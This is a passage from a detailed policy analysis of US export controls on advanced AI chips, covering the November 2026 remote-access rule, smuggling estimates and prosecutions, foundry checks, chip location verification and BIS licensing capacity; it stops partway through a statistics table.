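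The version of the Match Act in December's compromise defence bill spares the Korean and Taiwanese plants, because it exempts existing factories whose owners have both their headquarters and their ultimate parent outside China and other countries of concern. 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, notes that the act could help Samsung and SK Hynix by slowing CXMT and YMTC. The bill's approach is more sensible than the one BIS took in 2025, since it puts the tighter limits on the Chinese-owned factories that the controls were meant to restrain.

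Under the exemption, officials would still have to decide whether an empty cleanroom in Dalian is part of an existing factory, and a plant would lose its exemption if its owner sold it to a Chinese company. The exemption also applies only to the act's new controls, so even if the bill becomes law, Samsung and SK Hynix will still need BIS's permission to bring American equipment into their Chinese plants in 2027.

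## What should happen to data centres already serving Chinese companies?

Under § 744.24(b)(3) of the November 2026 rule, a data centre that was already renting more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, "or face future export restrictions". By contrast, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had more than three years of waivers and other permissions before their Chinese plants moved to annual licences. The data centres' chips are already installed, many of them in countries where the operator needed no permission to buy them, and BIS can stop a shipment to Malaysia far more easily than it can make a Malaysian company shut down a server.

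### Is the 90-day clause a ban?

"Must obtain" sounds like a legal duty, but the stated consequence of failing is trouble with later supplies, and no fine is mentioned. The fine is probably missing because an operator that keeps renting the same chips to the same customer is not exporting or transferring anything. BIS treats a new Chinese customer as a change of use, but here the use stays the same.

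The clause is therefore best understood as a way to put pressure on operators, since one that ignores it probably breaks no US law on 18 February. Few lawyers would advise a client to rely on that, because BIS might treat a renewed contract, or a move to different machines in the same building, as a transfer requiring a licence. The civil penalty for a violation can be twice the value of the transaction.

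It is also unclear what the threat adds. Suppliers already need licences to send new chips to a data centre while it serves Chinese customers above the threshold. The threat adds to this only if BIS goes further, for example by restricting the operator's other sites or putting the company on the Entity List, which could also cut off spare parts and software updates. BIS threatens evaders with the Entity List elsewhere in the rule, but the 90-day clause refers only to "restrictions".

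How well this threat works depends on what the operator wants to buy next. At $2 per chip-hour, renting out 5,000 H100s brings in about $88 million a year. A cloud company planning a billion-dollar expansion will give up that contract to protect its supply, especially if it can rent the chips to someone else. The threat is weakest against an operator that built one cluster for one Chinese developer and has no plans to grow, which is the kind BIS has most reason to worry about. Even if 5% of its chips fail each year and it can't replace them, it will still have about 4,500 of the 5,000 after two years.

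The timetable is tight even for an operator that wants to comply. The clause requires operators to hold a licence by the deadline, so one that applies promptly but gets no decision in time could end up in the same position as one that never applied. Comments on the rule close on 19 January, which leaves BIS 29 days to consider objections and change the clause before the deadline.

The 90 days apply only to data centres that were supplying large amounts of computing to these customers before 19 November. An operator that received its servers in October but planned to switch them on for a Beijing developer in December had no existing service to continue, so it needed a licence first.

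### Chips in transit

Morrison Foerster says the rule has a separate, conditional 30-day savings clause for goods already on their way. BIS usually limits such clauses to goods that were already aboard a carrier, or waiting at a dock to be loaded, under a genuine order. If this clause has the same terms, servers on a ship from Taiwan to Malaysia on 19 November could arrive without a licence until about 19 December, but servers still at the factory would need one even if the buyer had paid for them.

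The clause gave sellers little chance to rush, because the text took effect three days after it became public on 16 November. It also seems to protect only the delivery. If the servers join a cluster that serves Chinese companies above the threshold, the operator will presumably still need a licence to keep serving those companies after 17 February.

### What if the customer runs a recommender?

In BIS's introduction to the rule, the exception for commercial recommender systems comes directly after the 90-day clause, which suggests that the exception covers existing data centres too. In that case, an operator would not have to apply for a licence if its only large Chinese customer was an online retailer using the data centre to choose which products to show.

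The exception is harder to apply when a customer uses chips for several purposes. Suppose a Chinese video company rents 2,000 H100s and uses 1,400 to recommend videos and 600 to run a language model. Together the chips amount to about 31.6 million TPP, well above the threshold, but the 600 running the language model amount to 9.5 million, below it. If the exception removes recommender chips from the count, the operator needs no licence, and the customer has a strong incentive to describe as much of its work as possible as recommendation.

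An operator negotiating a new contract can insist on the right to check this, but one with an existing contract may lack that right and has until February to persuade the customer to grant it. Either way, BIS would learn nothing about the arrangement, because operators that rely on the exception don't apply for a licence. If each of them filed a short notice naming the customer and the number of chips, BIS would at least know where the large exempt clusters are.

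### Were the earlier arrangements legal?

The rule also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres to which Chinese-headquartered companies had remote access. Whether these assertions are correct matters because General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to use, service, finance or resell an item knowing that it was exported illegally. BIS invoked this prohibition in May 2025 against certain Chinese-designed chips. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* explains that data centres would have had to stop using those chips until BIS authorised them, and that the prohibition also affected lenders. If BIS applied the same reasoning to Nvidia chips in Malaysia, a licence for future rentals might not make a cluster legal.

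BIS has a strong case where a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary bought the chips. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) traces the licence requirement for these buyers to an end-user control of November 2023. Exporters became unsure of the requirement after May 2025, but they had some warning. A 2025 article in the National Law Review stated that chip controls older than the AI Diffusion Rule remained in effect, and Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* also treats this requirement as still in effect.

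Yet BIS did not act as though it had discovered a year of illegal exports. It published the guidance on a Sunday, which Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, call a rare weekend release. But according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the guidance neither made data centres stop using the chips nor cut off servicing. General Prohibition 10 would have given BIS grounds to demand both. Officials may have doubted their legal position, or they may not have wanted to shut down working data centres in friendly countries.

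Citing BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014, Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that US export controls did not bar chip rentals before November 2026. BIS's best counterargument is its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued on 13 May 2025 as an update to its earlier opinions. In it, BIS warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in D:5 countries or Macau. It then listed activities that might need a licence, including supplying chips to foreign data-centre companies.

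Lawyers summarised the reach of BIS's May 2025 guidance differently. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* says that supplying a data centre might need a licence if the chips were used to train models for Chinese-headquartered companies. Crowell & Moring and Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* both add the condition that someone must know the model will serve a military-intelligence or weapons purpose or user. If that condition applies, a data centre that helped a Chinese retailer train a shopping assistant did nothing wrong. Otherwise, most large training runs for Chinese companies on foreign chips since May 2025 are suspect.

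The narrower reading is more convincing because the statement relied on older catch-all controls that already had this condition, and a policy statement can't remove it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says that the May 2025 documents were not regulations but did set new standards for what exporters should know, which gives BIS an argument in some cases. Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so an operator that had read the warning could not easily plead ignorance if its customer turned out to work with the Chinese military. But BIS wrote only of a "potential", which is well short of a high probability for an ordinary commercial customer.

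The statement was also about training, while many companies rent chips to run models they have already trained. And BIS introduced § 744.24 as establishing "new restrictions", which it would hardly have needed to write if renting had generally required a licence already.

BIS can't fix this by retroactively declaring the old rentals illegal. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency may not make retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly given it that power. But an operator might have trouble getting a court to hear that argument, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual lawsuits against agencies. The operator might have to wait until BIS tried to penalise it.

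This dispute could undermine the 90-day clause. To apply for a licence, an operator has to tell BIS which Chinese companies it serves and with how many chips. If BIS maintains that the service was illegal, the application is close to a confession, so an operator with doubts about its past has a reason not to apply. BIS could remove that reason by promising not to penalise ordinary commercial rentals that operators disclose before the deadline. It would give up few cases it was likely to win and would learn where the chips are.

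### How much computing is at stake?

BIS published no figure, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes. The best available number is a rough estimate from a chip-industry source in The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, who said exporters had shipped "hundreds of thousands" of advanced chips through the opening that lasted from May 2025 to May 2026. The article names Malaysia as one place where Chinese AI companies' subsidiaries may have received them. The 90-day clause probably covers such sites too, since a subsidiary's data centre supplies computing to a Chinese-headquartered group even if no outside customer rents it.

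If the number was 200,000 and all were B200s, their combined TPP would be 7.2 billion, equal to about 455,000 H100s. That is roughly half the computing power that BIS approved for China itself between December 2025 and May 2026, if those licences were all for H200s. The B200s would matter more in practice, though, because most of the H200s never reached the mainland. The estimate comes from one anonymous person, and the real number could be far smaller.

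More is known about individual deals. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data centre whose customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai developer. At a TPP of about 40,000 each, the chips total about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold. Malaysia's trade minister said in 2024 that ByteDance planned to invest about 10 billion ringgit ($2.1 billion) in an AI hub there. Assuming $50,000 per chip for servers, buildings and power equipment, that would pay for about 42,000 H100s, though an announced investment is only a rough guide to what a company builds. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies.

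Overseas chips seem to be essential for at least one developer. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas Nvidia chips. If the pace of its releases depends mainly on computing power, this implies that about half of the computing power it uses is abroad. But a total loss is the worst case, since Moonshot could apply for licences through its suppliers or spread its work over several unrelated data centres, each below the threshold.

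### Four ways to treat existing data centres

BIS chose to require a licence from every existing data centre above the threshold. It could instead have exempted these data centres, frozen them at their current capacity or given them a fixed period to wind the business down. The options differ greatly in how much computing a customer would get. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia under a contract with two years left, and the operator has agreed to double the number after one year. The contract would give the developer 30,000 chip-years of computing (10,000 in the first year and 20,000 in the second).

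| Treatment | Computing denied over two years | Broken contracts | Likely reaction of the host country | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption, including growth | None | None | Little objection | Easy, since only the starting date matters |
| Freeze at current capacity | 33% | Only the promised expansion | Mild | Hard, since officials must know who uses which chips |
| Steady wind-down over one year | 83% | Most, unless they allow for changes in export rules | Strongest | Fairly easy once the period ends |
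| Licence for all | 33% if BIS licenses current capacity; 92% if it refuses everything | Those that BIS refuses | Depends on who gets licences | Good information, but the most work |

The percentages hold only if the developer can't get the computing elsewhere. Every treatment except full exemption encourages the developer to split its rentals among unrelated operators, each below the threshold.

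A Malaysian operator's contract with its customer is probably under Malaysian, Singaporean or English law, and a US rule doesn't automatically excuse the operator from it. Many contracts let a party withdraw if export rules make its performance illegal. A formal refusal from BIS would help an operator rely on such a term, but a vague threat about future supplies might not. An operator that withdrew because of such a threat could lose a lawsuit for doing what Washington wanted. In this respect, a clear ban would treat operators better than the present clause does.

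A large cloud company with assets in China could face a penalty whether it obeyed the United States or China. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened to respond if the United States went ahead unilaterally. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 already allows Chinese companies to sue those who carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them.

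Host governments have less at stake in the computing, because demand for AI chips is strong and other customers would probably take over the machines. They are more likely to resent another country deciding who may rent servers on their territory. Malaysia and Indonesia have an extra grievance, because a wind-down would make local operators lose their Chinese customers just as the new licence requirement made it harder to buy the hardware that attracts new customers. Their American competitors are exempt from that requirement.

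A freeze would avoid most of this trouble, but BIS would need a reliable starting figure. The validated end user programme offers a model. Export Compliance Daily reports that data centres approved under the 2024 programme must send BIS an inventory twice a year of the chips they have received, with the dates and recipients. This would show whether a site had grown but not who was using the chips, so a freeze would also need records of each customer's use. A wind-down is simpler to check because no large Chinese customer should remain after the final date. A reseller could hide such a customer under either system, though.

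The right treatment depends on the size of the cluster. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s can provide 21.6 million chip-hours, enough for more than seven training runs like the one DeepSeek reported for V3. Any relief for a cluster that large carries a serious risk, so BIS should review each case and quickly refuse those it finds dangerous. A Chinese carmaker that uses 1,500 H100s for its voice assistant poses a much smaller risk, and reviewing its application would take time away from the large clusters.

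BIS could therefore let the smaller arrangements continue automatically, capped at their current level, and keep individual licences for the rest. If the dividing line were 100 million TPP, about 6,300 H100s, an operator below it would register its Chinese customers and report their use twice a year. BIS could do this through a temporary general licence, without waiting for Congress. The line would give developers a reason to split their rentals among operators just below it, as the 12 million threshold already does. But every registration would list the operator's Chinese customers, so BIS could add up what each developer rents across operators.

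## Do changes in the gate stop smuggling and front companies?

BIS can add up the compute a Chinese developer rents only if data-centre operators tell the truth about their customers and still have the chips. Some buyers bypass the licensing gate by smuggling chips into China. A front company goes through the gate but claims that it will use the chips in its own data centre when it is buying them for someone in China. Large schemes often combine a false claim at the sale with an unlicensed shipment afterwards. A licence review can expose the false claim, but it can't detect an unreported shipment.

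### How many chips reach China illegally?

The best-known early estimate of chip smuggling to China is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes many times under different assumptions. In one, shell companies bought small batches from resellers. In the other, front companies set up real cloud businesses, bought large batches and shipped part of them on. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stock figures implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers those figures unreliable.

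The research group Epoch AI has made a newer estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers 2024 and 2025, and converts each type of chip into H100s according to its speed with 8-bit numbers. These are its median estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Year | Chips smuggled | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
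| Both years | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Computing power grew faster than the number of chips because smugglers moved on to Nvidia's Blackwell generation in 2025.

Epoch AI's published total combines two estimates. For the first, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this for false claims and failed shipments, then scaled it up on the assumption that authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of the smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle, and got about 700,000.

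The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which Epoch AI thought could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Without the discounts, 300,000 detected H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000 at an 80% detection rate and 3 million at 10%. The published range is narrower because it blends the two methods, but both rely partly on the same news stories, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

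Even the low end is a lot of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips its companies rent abroad. On the median estimate, smuggled chips make up just under a quarter of that.

Trade statistics give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the largest US prosecution. But countries often disagree about where a shipment came from, and some of the servers may have contained no controlled chips.

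Stricter export rules can increase smuggling. The technology analyst Gregory Allen told a House committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, when BIS restricted the A800 and H800. Industry sources told him that large operations were running by early 2024. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips into China in the roughly three months after the H20 was restricted in April 2025.

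Epoch AI puts that quarter's smuggling at the equivalent of about 44,000 H100s. Legal H20 sales had supplied the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s in little more than a year, or roughly 45,000 a quarter. These figures suggest that smuggling can reach the scale of the legal trade a new rule cuts off, though some of it would have happened without the rule. The rule still has an effect, because smuggled servers can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

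### What have the courts established?

The largest US case concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of its founders, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers while posing as their final user. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. They also allege that the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, and later used some of the replicas to prepare for a US government inspection.

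Sun pleaded guilty in October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw is awaiting trial and denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang is a fugitive. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't prove the case against Liaw or show how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

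Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes several smaller cases. It is easier to judge how firm the total is with the status of each case beside it:

| Case | Chips | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | about 80,000 | One guilty plea; other defendants deny the charges or are fugitives |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | Press reports of missing chips; separate charges against three people |
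| Singapore server sales | about 15,600 | Singapore charged three people with fraud in 2025 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | US prosecutors brought charges in 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | US prosecutors brought charges in 2025 |

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about 89% of the computing power on that list, so most of the evidence about the scale of smuggling is still allegation. A verdict in either case could change the estimates considerably.

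Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, though some may have been in transit or in storage.

On 8 December 2026 US prosecutors added a Chinese citizen, Shuwei Shao, to the Super Micro case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Prosecutors say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. They also say, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), that one of Shao's companies develops parts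 for Chinese missiles and radar. Shao is a fugitive. The indictment does not charge Megaspeed.

US law enforcement appears to have officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling for the first time, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). The charges also raise the possibility that Epoch AI counted some chips twice. In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro scheme as separate, partly because Megaspeed seemed to buy from other suppliers.

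Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Jensen Huang of wrongdoing. In early December, Huang testified to a Senate committee that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list. He said diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer". Oreskovic also relays a New York Times report, based on US intelligence sources, that several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. No court has examined that claim.

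### Would licences for transit countries have helped?

The front company in the Super Micro case would probably have needed a licence under the November 2026 requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. It might still have fooled the officials reviewing its application, because the defendants allegedly gave the manufacturer false documents much like those an application would contain.

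Some facts about a buyer, such as its power supply, are harder to fake than others. Prosecutors say the company could not have stored or used all the servers it bought. If each chip and its share of the server drew about 1.5 kilowatts, 80,000 chips would have needed about 120 megawatts, before cooling. A site that large needs a grid connection, which the local electricity company could confirm. An official who asked for proof of a connection could have exposed the scheme without visiting the warehouse.

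A real cloud company would pass this test more easily. A buyer with enough electricity for 136,000 chips could run 86,000 of them and ship the rest to China. Someone has to count the chips after delivery to notice the diversion.

Transit licences would also not have applied to the initial sales in the smaller US cases, because domestic sales need no export licence. Hao Global was in Texas, Janford Realtor in Florida and ALX Solutions in California. The later shipment to China already needs a licence, but smugglers don't apply for one. Requiring licences for more foreign countries gives these buyers another reason to buy in the United States.

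The new requirement is most useful against large orders from buyers that have no way to use the chips. It also forces a front company to lie to the government, not just to the seller, which creates a record for investigators. It delays a university's order for one server while preventing very little.

### Can ownership tests find a front company?

The headquarters test catches a Chinese company's own subsidiaries but is less useful against a company like Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore. A front company's registered owner may have no visible connection to the real customer, in which case an exporter who checks the register carefully will find nothing wrong.

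The affiliates rule of September 2025 has a 50% ownership threshold and the same weakness. It adds together the stakes of all listed owners, so if two listed companies own 30% and 25% of a server dealer, the rule covers the dealer. If one of them sells a 10% stake to a friendly investor, the total falls to 45% and the rule no longer covers the dealer, although the same people may still control it. The rule partly addresses this by making exporters investigate when they know of a listed owner but not the size of its stake. If they can't find out, they need a licence.

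The affiliates rule also adds less for AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test already covers Chinese groups whether or not they are on a list. It matters mainly when the listed owners are elsewhere or when no single owner is the parent. Unless BIS extended the suspension, exporters have had to apply the 50% test again since 9 November 2026.

These tests still make smuggling harder. A Chinese company that can't order through its own subsidiary has to trust outsiders with a lot of money, and each of them could become a witness. CNAS recommends paying such witnesses, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. The maximum civil penalty is twice the transaction's value, so the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case could bring a fine of just over $1 billion, and a 10% reward would be about $100 million.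 But the government would have to collect the penalty first, which is difficult when the defendants are abroad.

### Front companies that order new chips

A front company can also ask a foundry to make chips to its own design. In October 2024 TSMC told US officials that it might have made chips that ended up with Huawei, which had been on the Entity List since 2019. Press reports named the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denied doing business with Huawei.

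Government officials later told a Washington think tank that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing. Each has roughly a third of an H100's computing power. If the number is right, Huawei obtained the equivalent of about 650,000 H100s, before losses in packaging, through one deception at a foundry. That nearly equals Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, though Huawei's chips are harder to use.

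BIS responded in January 2025 by presuming that chips made with processes of roughly the 16-nanometre generation or better are controlled data-centre chips, unless the designer is approved or authorised. A foundry can overcome the presumption if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion) and a trusted company does the packaging. The limit applies to the total across all dies in the package, so a designer can't avoid it by splitting a large chip into small pieces. Foundries must also report to BIS on some of their customers.

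This rule is better suited to catching front companies than a server licence is, because the foundry has the chip's complete design. A designer can lie about who will buy a chip, but it can't hide 80 billion transistors from the foundry. The presumption would have applied to Sophgo's chips, so TSMC would have had to count their transistors or apply for a licence.

Authorised designers are the weak point. Their status depends largely on where they and their parent companies are headquartered, so a front company in a trusted country could qualify. BIS's tightening of the presumption in November 2026 partly addresses this, since it covers designers from Singapore and Malaysia, where a small design company would be easy to set up.

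### How can a chip prove where it is?

Licences, ownership tests and foundry checks all take place before delivery. Location verification takes place afterwards. A server at a known place sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and this one has to go there and back. Therefore:

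greatest possible distance in kilometres = 150 × reply time in milliseconds

Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so the realistic limit is nearer 100 kilometres per millisecond.

| Reply time | Absolute limit | Limit over fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 13 milliseconds | 1,950 km | 1,300 km |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | 3,000 km |

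Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be in Johor, just across the Malaysian border. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a signed reply within 13 milliseconds proves that the chip is not in Hainan or anywhere farther north in China. A chip in Johor should easily reply in time, even if it needs a few milliseconds to produce the signature.

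The method can show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because busy networks and indirect routes can slow the reply. A chip in Johor may therefore look as though it could be in China. The method is also harder to use close to China's border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a single server there would need a reply within about one millisecond to show that a chip isn't across the border. Servers farther from the border may help narrow down the location.

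Forwarding the message from Singapore to a chip in China would not defeat the test, because the extra distance would delay the reply. But if someone copied the secret key out of the chip, any computer in Singapore could answer in its place, so the test depends on how well the key is protected.

A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, which stops it from responding. Chips that are broken, in storage or on a private network also stop responding, so one unresponsive chip is weak evidence of smuggling. A high proportion at one company is a reason to investigate. If 1% of an operator's chips are unresponsive, faults may explain it. In Megaspeed's case, 50,000 missing chips would have been about 37% of those it had imported.

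Location verification can't identify who is using a chip. A processor in Johor returns the same result whether a Malaysian bank or a developer in Beijing is renting it. Location verification would therefore help enforce the rules on shipments but not the November 2026 control on remote use.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of this checking. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025. It became part of the compromise defence bill, which was still awaiting final votes on 9 December 2026.

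*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Secretary a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, as far as practicable, "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can be software, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections would count. If the final text keeps that timetable and becomes law in December 2026, the requirement could start as late as December 2027.

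The act could therefore lead to very different systems. The Commerce Department might require automatic replies from every chip, or accept inspections and statements from companies. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case supports the objection. A company's own statement would be even weaker evidence, because a front company would lie.

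The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

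In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. This suggests that tracking is possible when the owner cooperates, but it doesn't show that the tool would work if the owner tried to falsify the chips' location. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

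Nvidia's security objection is stronger. In August 2025 the company argued that hidden controls or remote off switches in its chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. A location check needs neither, because the chip only has to sign a message. But it needs a protected key and a way to send the reply, and foreign customers may worry that the US government will later ask for more. Letting customers inspect the software and see what it sends would ease much of this concern, though probably not Beijing's, given its earlier complaints about the H20.

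Huang's remark about distant customers supports tracking. A seller rarely knows its customer's customers, but a location check works no matter how many companies have owned the chip. The check wouldn't cover chips that smugglers already have, because their owners won't install new software voluntarily. The requirement as quoted also covers only exported chips, so a front company in Texas could buy chips without the mechanism unless manufacturers put it in every chip they sell.

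### Could tracking replace some licences?

In the earlier model of licence review, 50 of the 1,000 buyers planned to divert their chips, and ordinary review led to a loss of $2,438 million. Suppose BIS instead lets everyone buy without individual review, and tracking costs $50,000 per sale and prevents 60% of the harm from diversion, the same share as review. The remaining diversion costs $2,000 million and the tracking $50 million, for a total of $2,050 million. Most of the saving comes from honest buyers whom reviewers would have refused by mistake. Tracking would need to prevent about 52% of the harm to do as well as review.

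Stopping smuggling may be difficult, because tracking detects a diversion only after the chips are gone. In the Super Micro case, $510 million of servers allegedly left in about three weeks. At that pace, quarterly checks might not have caught the diversion until roughly $2 billion worth had reached China. Weekly checks would have limited the loss to less than $200 million if the manufacturer had stopped shipping as soon as the chips stopped responding.

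BIS could reduce the risk further by limiting new buyers to small orders at first. A buyer might receive 1,000 chips and qualify for more only after those chips had reported from the approved site for several months. A front company that immediately shipped its first chips to China would not qualify for more. If it waited to ship them, it would have to pay for a working data centre while the chips became outdated.

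CNAS suggests that BIS could already use the ordinary licensing process to make importers regularly prove where their chips are. BIS can do this only where a licence is required, which is a good argument for requiring one in Malaysia even if officials can't reliably spot a front company from its application. BIS could then exempt small buyers whose chips keep reporting their location. If a university's eight-chip server did disappear, the harm would be tiny compared with that from a single large front company.

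For orders of thousands of chips, tracking would be a useful addition to a licence but a poor replacement for one. Officials would still need to check the buyer's power supply before delivery and find out who was using the chips after delivery. They would also need inspectors who could reach a site quickly if its chips stopped responding.

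## Can the licensing office judge the cases it is sent?

Tracking can show that a chip has gone missing, but officials still have to decide beforehand which buyers may receive large orders. The BIS licensing staff who make those decisions have hardly grown in number since 2013. They also handle applications to export firearms, laboratory equipment and many other products, so each new rule on AI chips takes time from their other work.

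### How an application moves through the government

Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets out the steps for reviewing a license application. Congress put the order's time limits into law in 2018, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. BIS has nine days to look over an application and refer it to the Defense, Energy and State departments, which have 30 days to recommend an outcome. The order treats a department that doesn't reply in time as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees.

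| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed, including time to appeal | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Referral | Defense, Energy and State make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | 19 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Senior officials, by majority | 16 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet members, by majority | 16 | 90 |

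An unresolved case is supposed to go to the president after 90 days. The count pauses in a few situations, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question. But missing the deadline has no automatic effect, so an overdue application stays pending.

The Commerce Department has an advantage in these disputes. The chair of the Operating Committee doesn't have to follow the majority, and another department can appeal only if a Senate-confirmed official (or someone acting in such a post) signs the request. A Defense Department analyst worried about a data centre in Malaysia therefore has to persuade one of these officials to appeal.

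Reviewers also have trouble getting the files, officials from the three departments say in GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). BIS writes reports on whether particular foreign buyers are reliable, but keeps them on a classified site that few people at Defense or Energy can open. Energy officials don't always know that a report exists. Some reviewers have recommended denial just to start the dispute process, because BIS then has to share more information.

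Defense officials also said that BIS had removed conditions agreed by the Operating Committee from seven licences. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases, and said that the conditions repeated the exporter's promises or didn't apply to the sale. Those may be good reasons, but the other departments found out only when they looked up old licences as precedents. The January 2026 policy on sales to China relies heavily on conditions, so a reviewer who agrees to a sale needs to know that they will stay in the licence. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendation to consult the other departments before removing conditions.

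### What the figures show

The latest official numbers come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, and GAO's audit gives earlier ones. Some of the 2025 figures cover the calendar year rather than the fiscal year.

| | 2013 | 2023 | 2025 |
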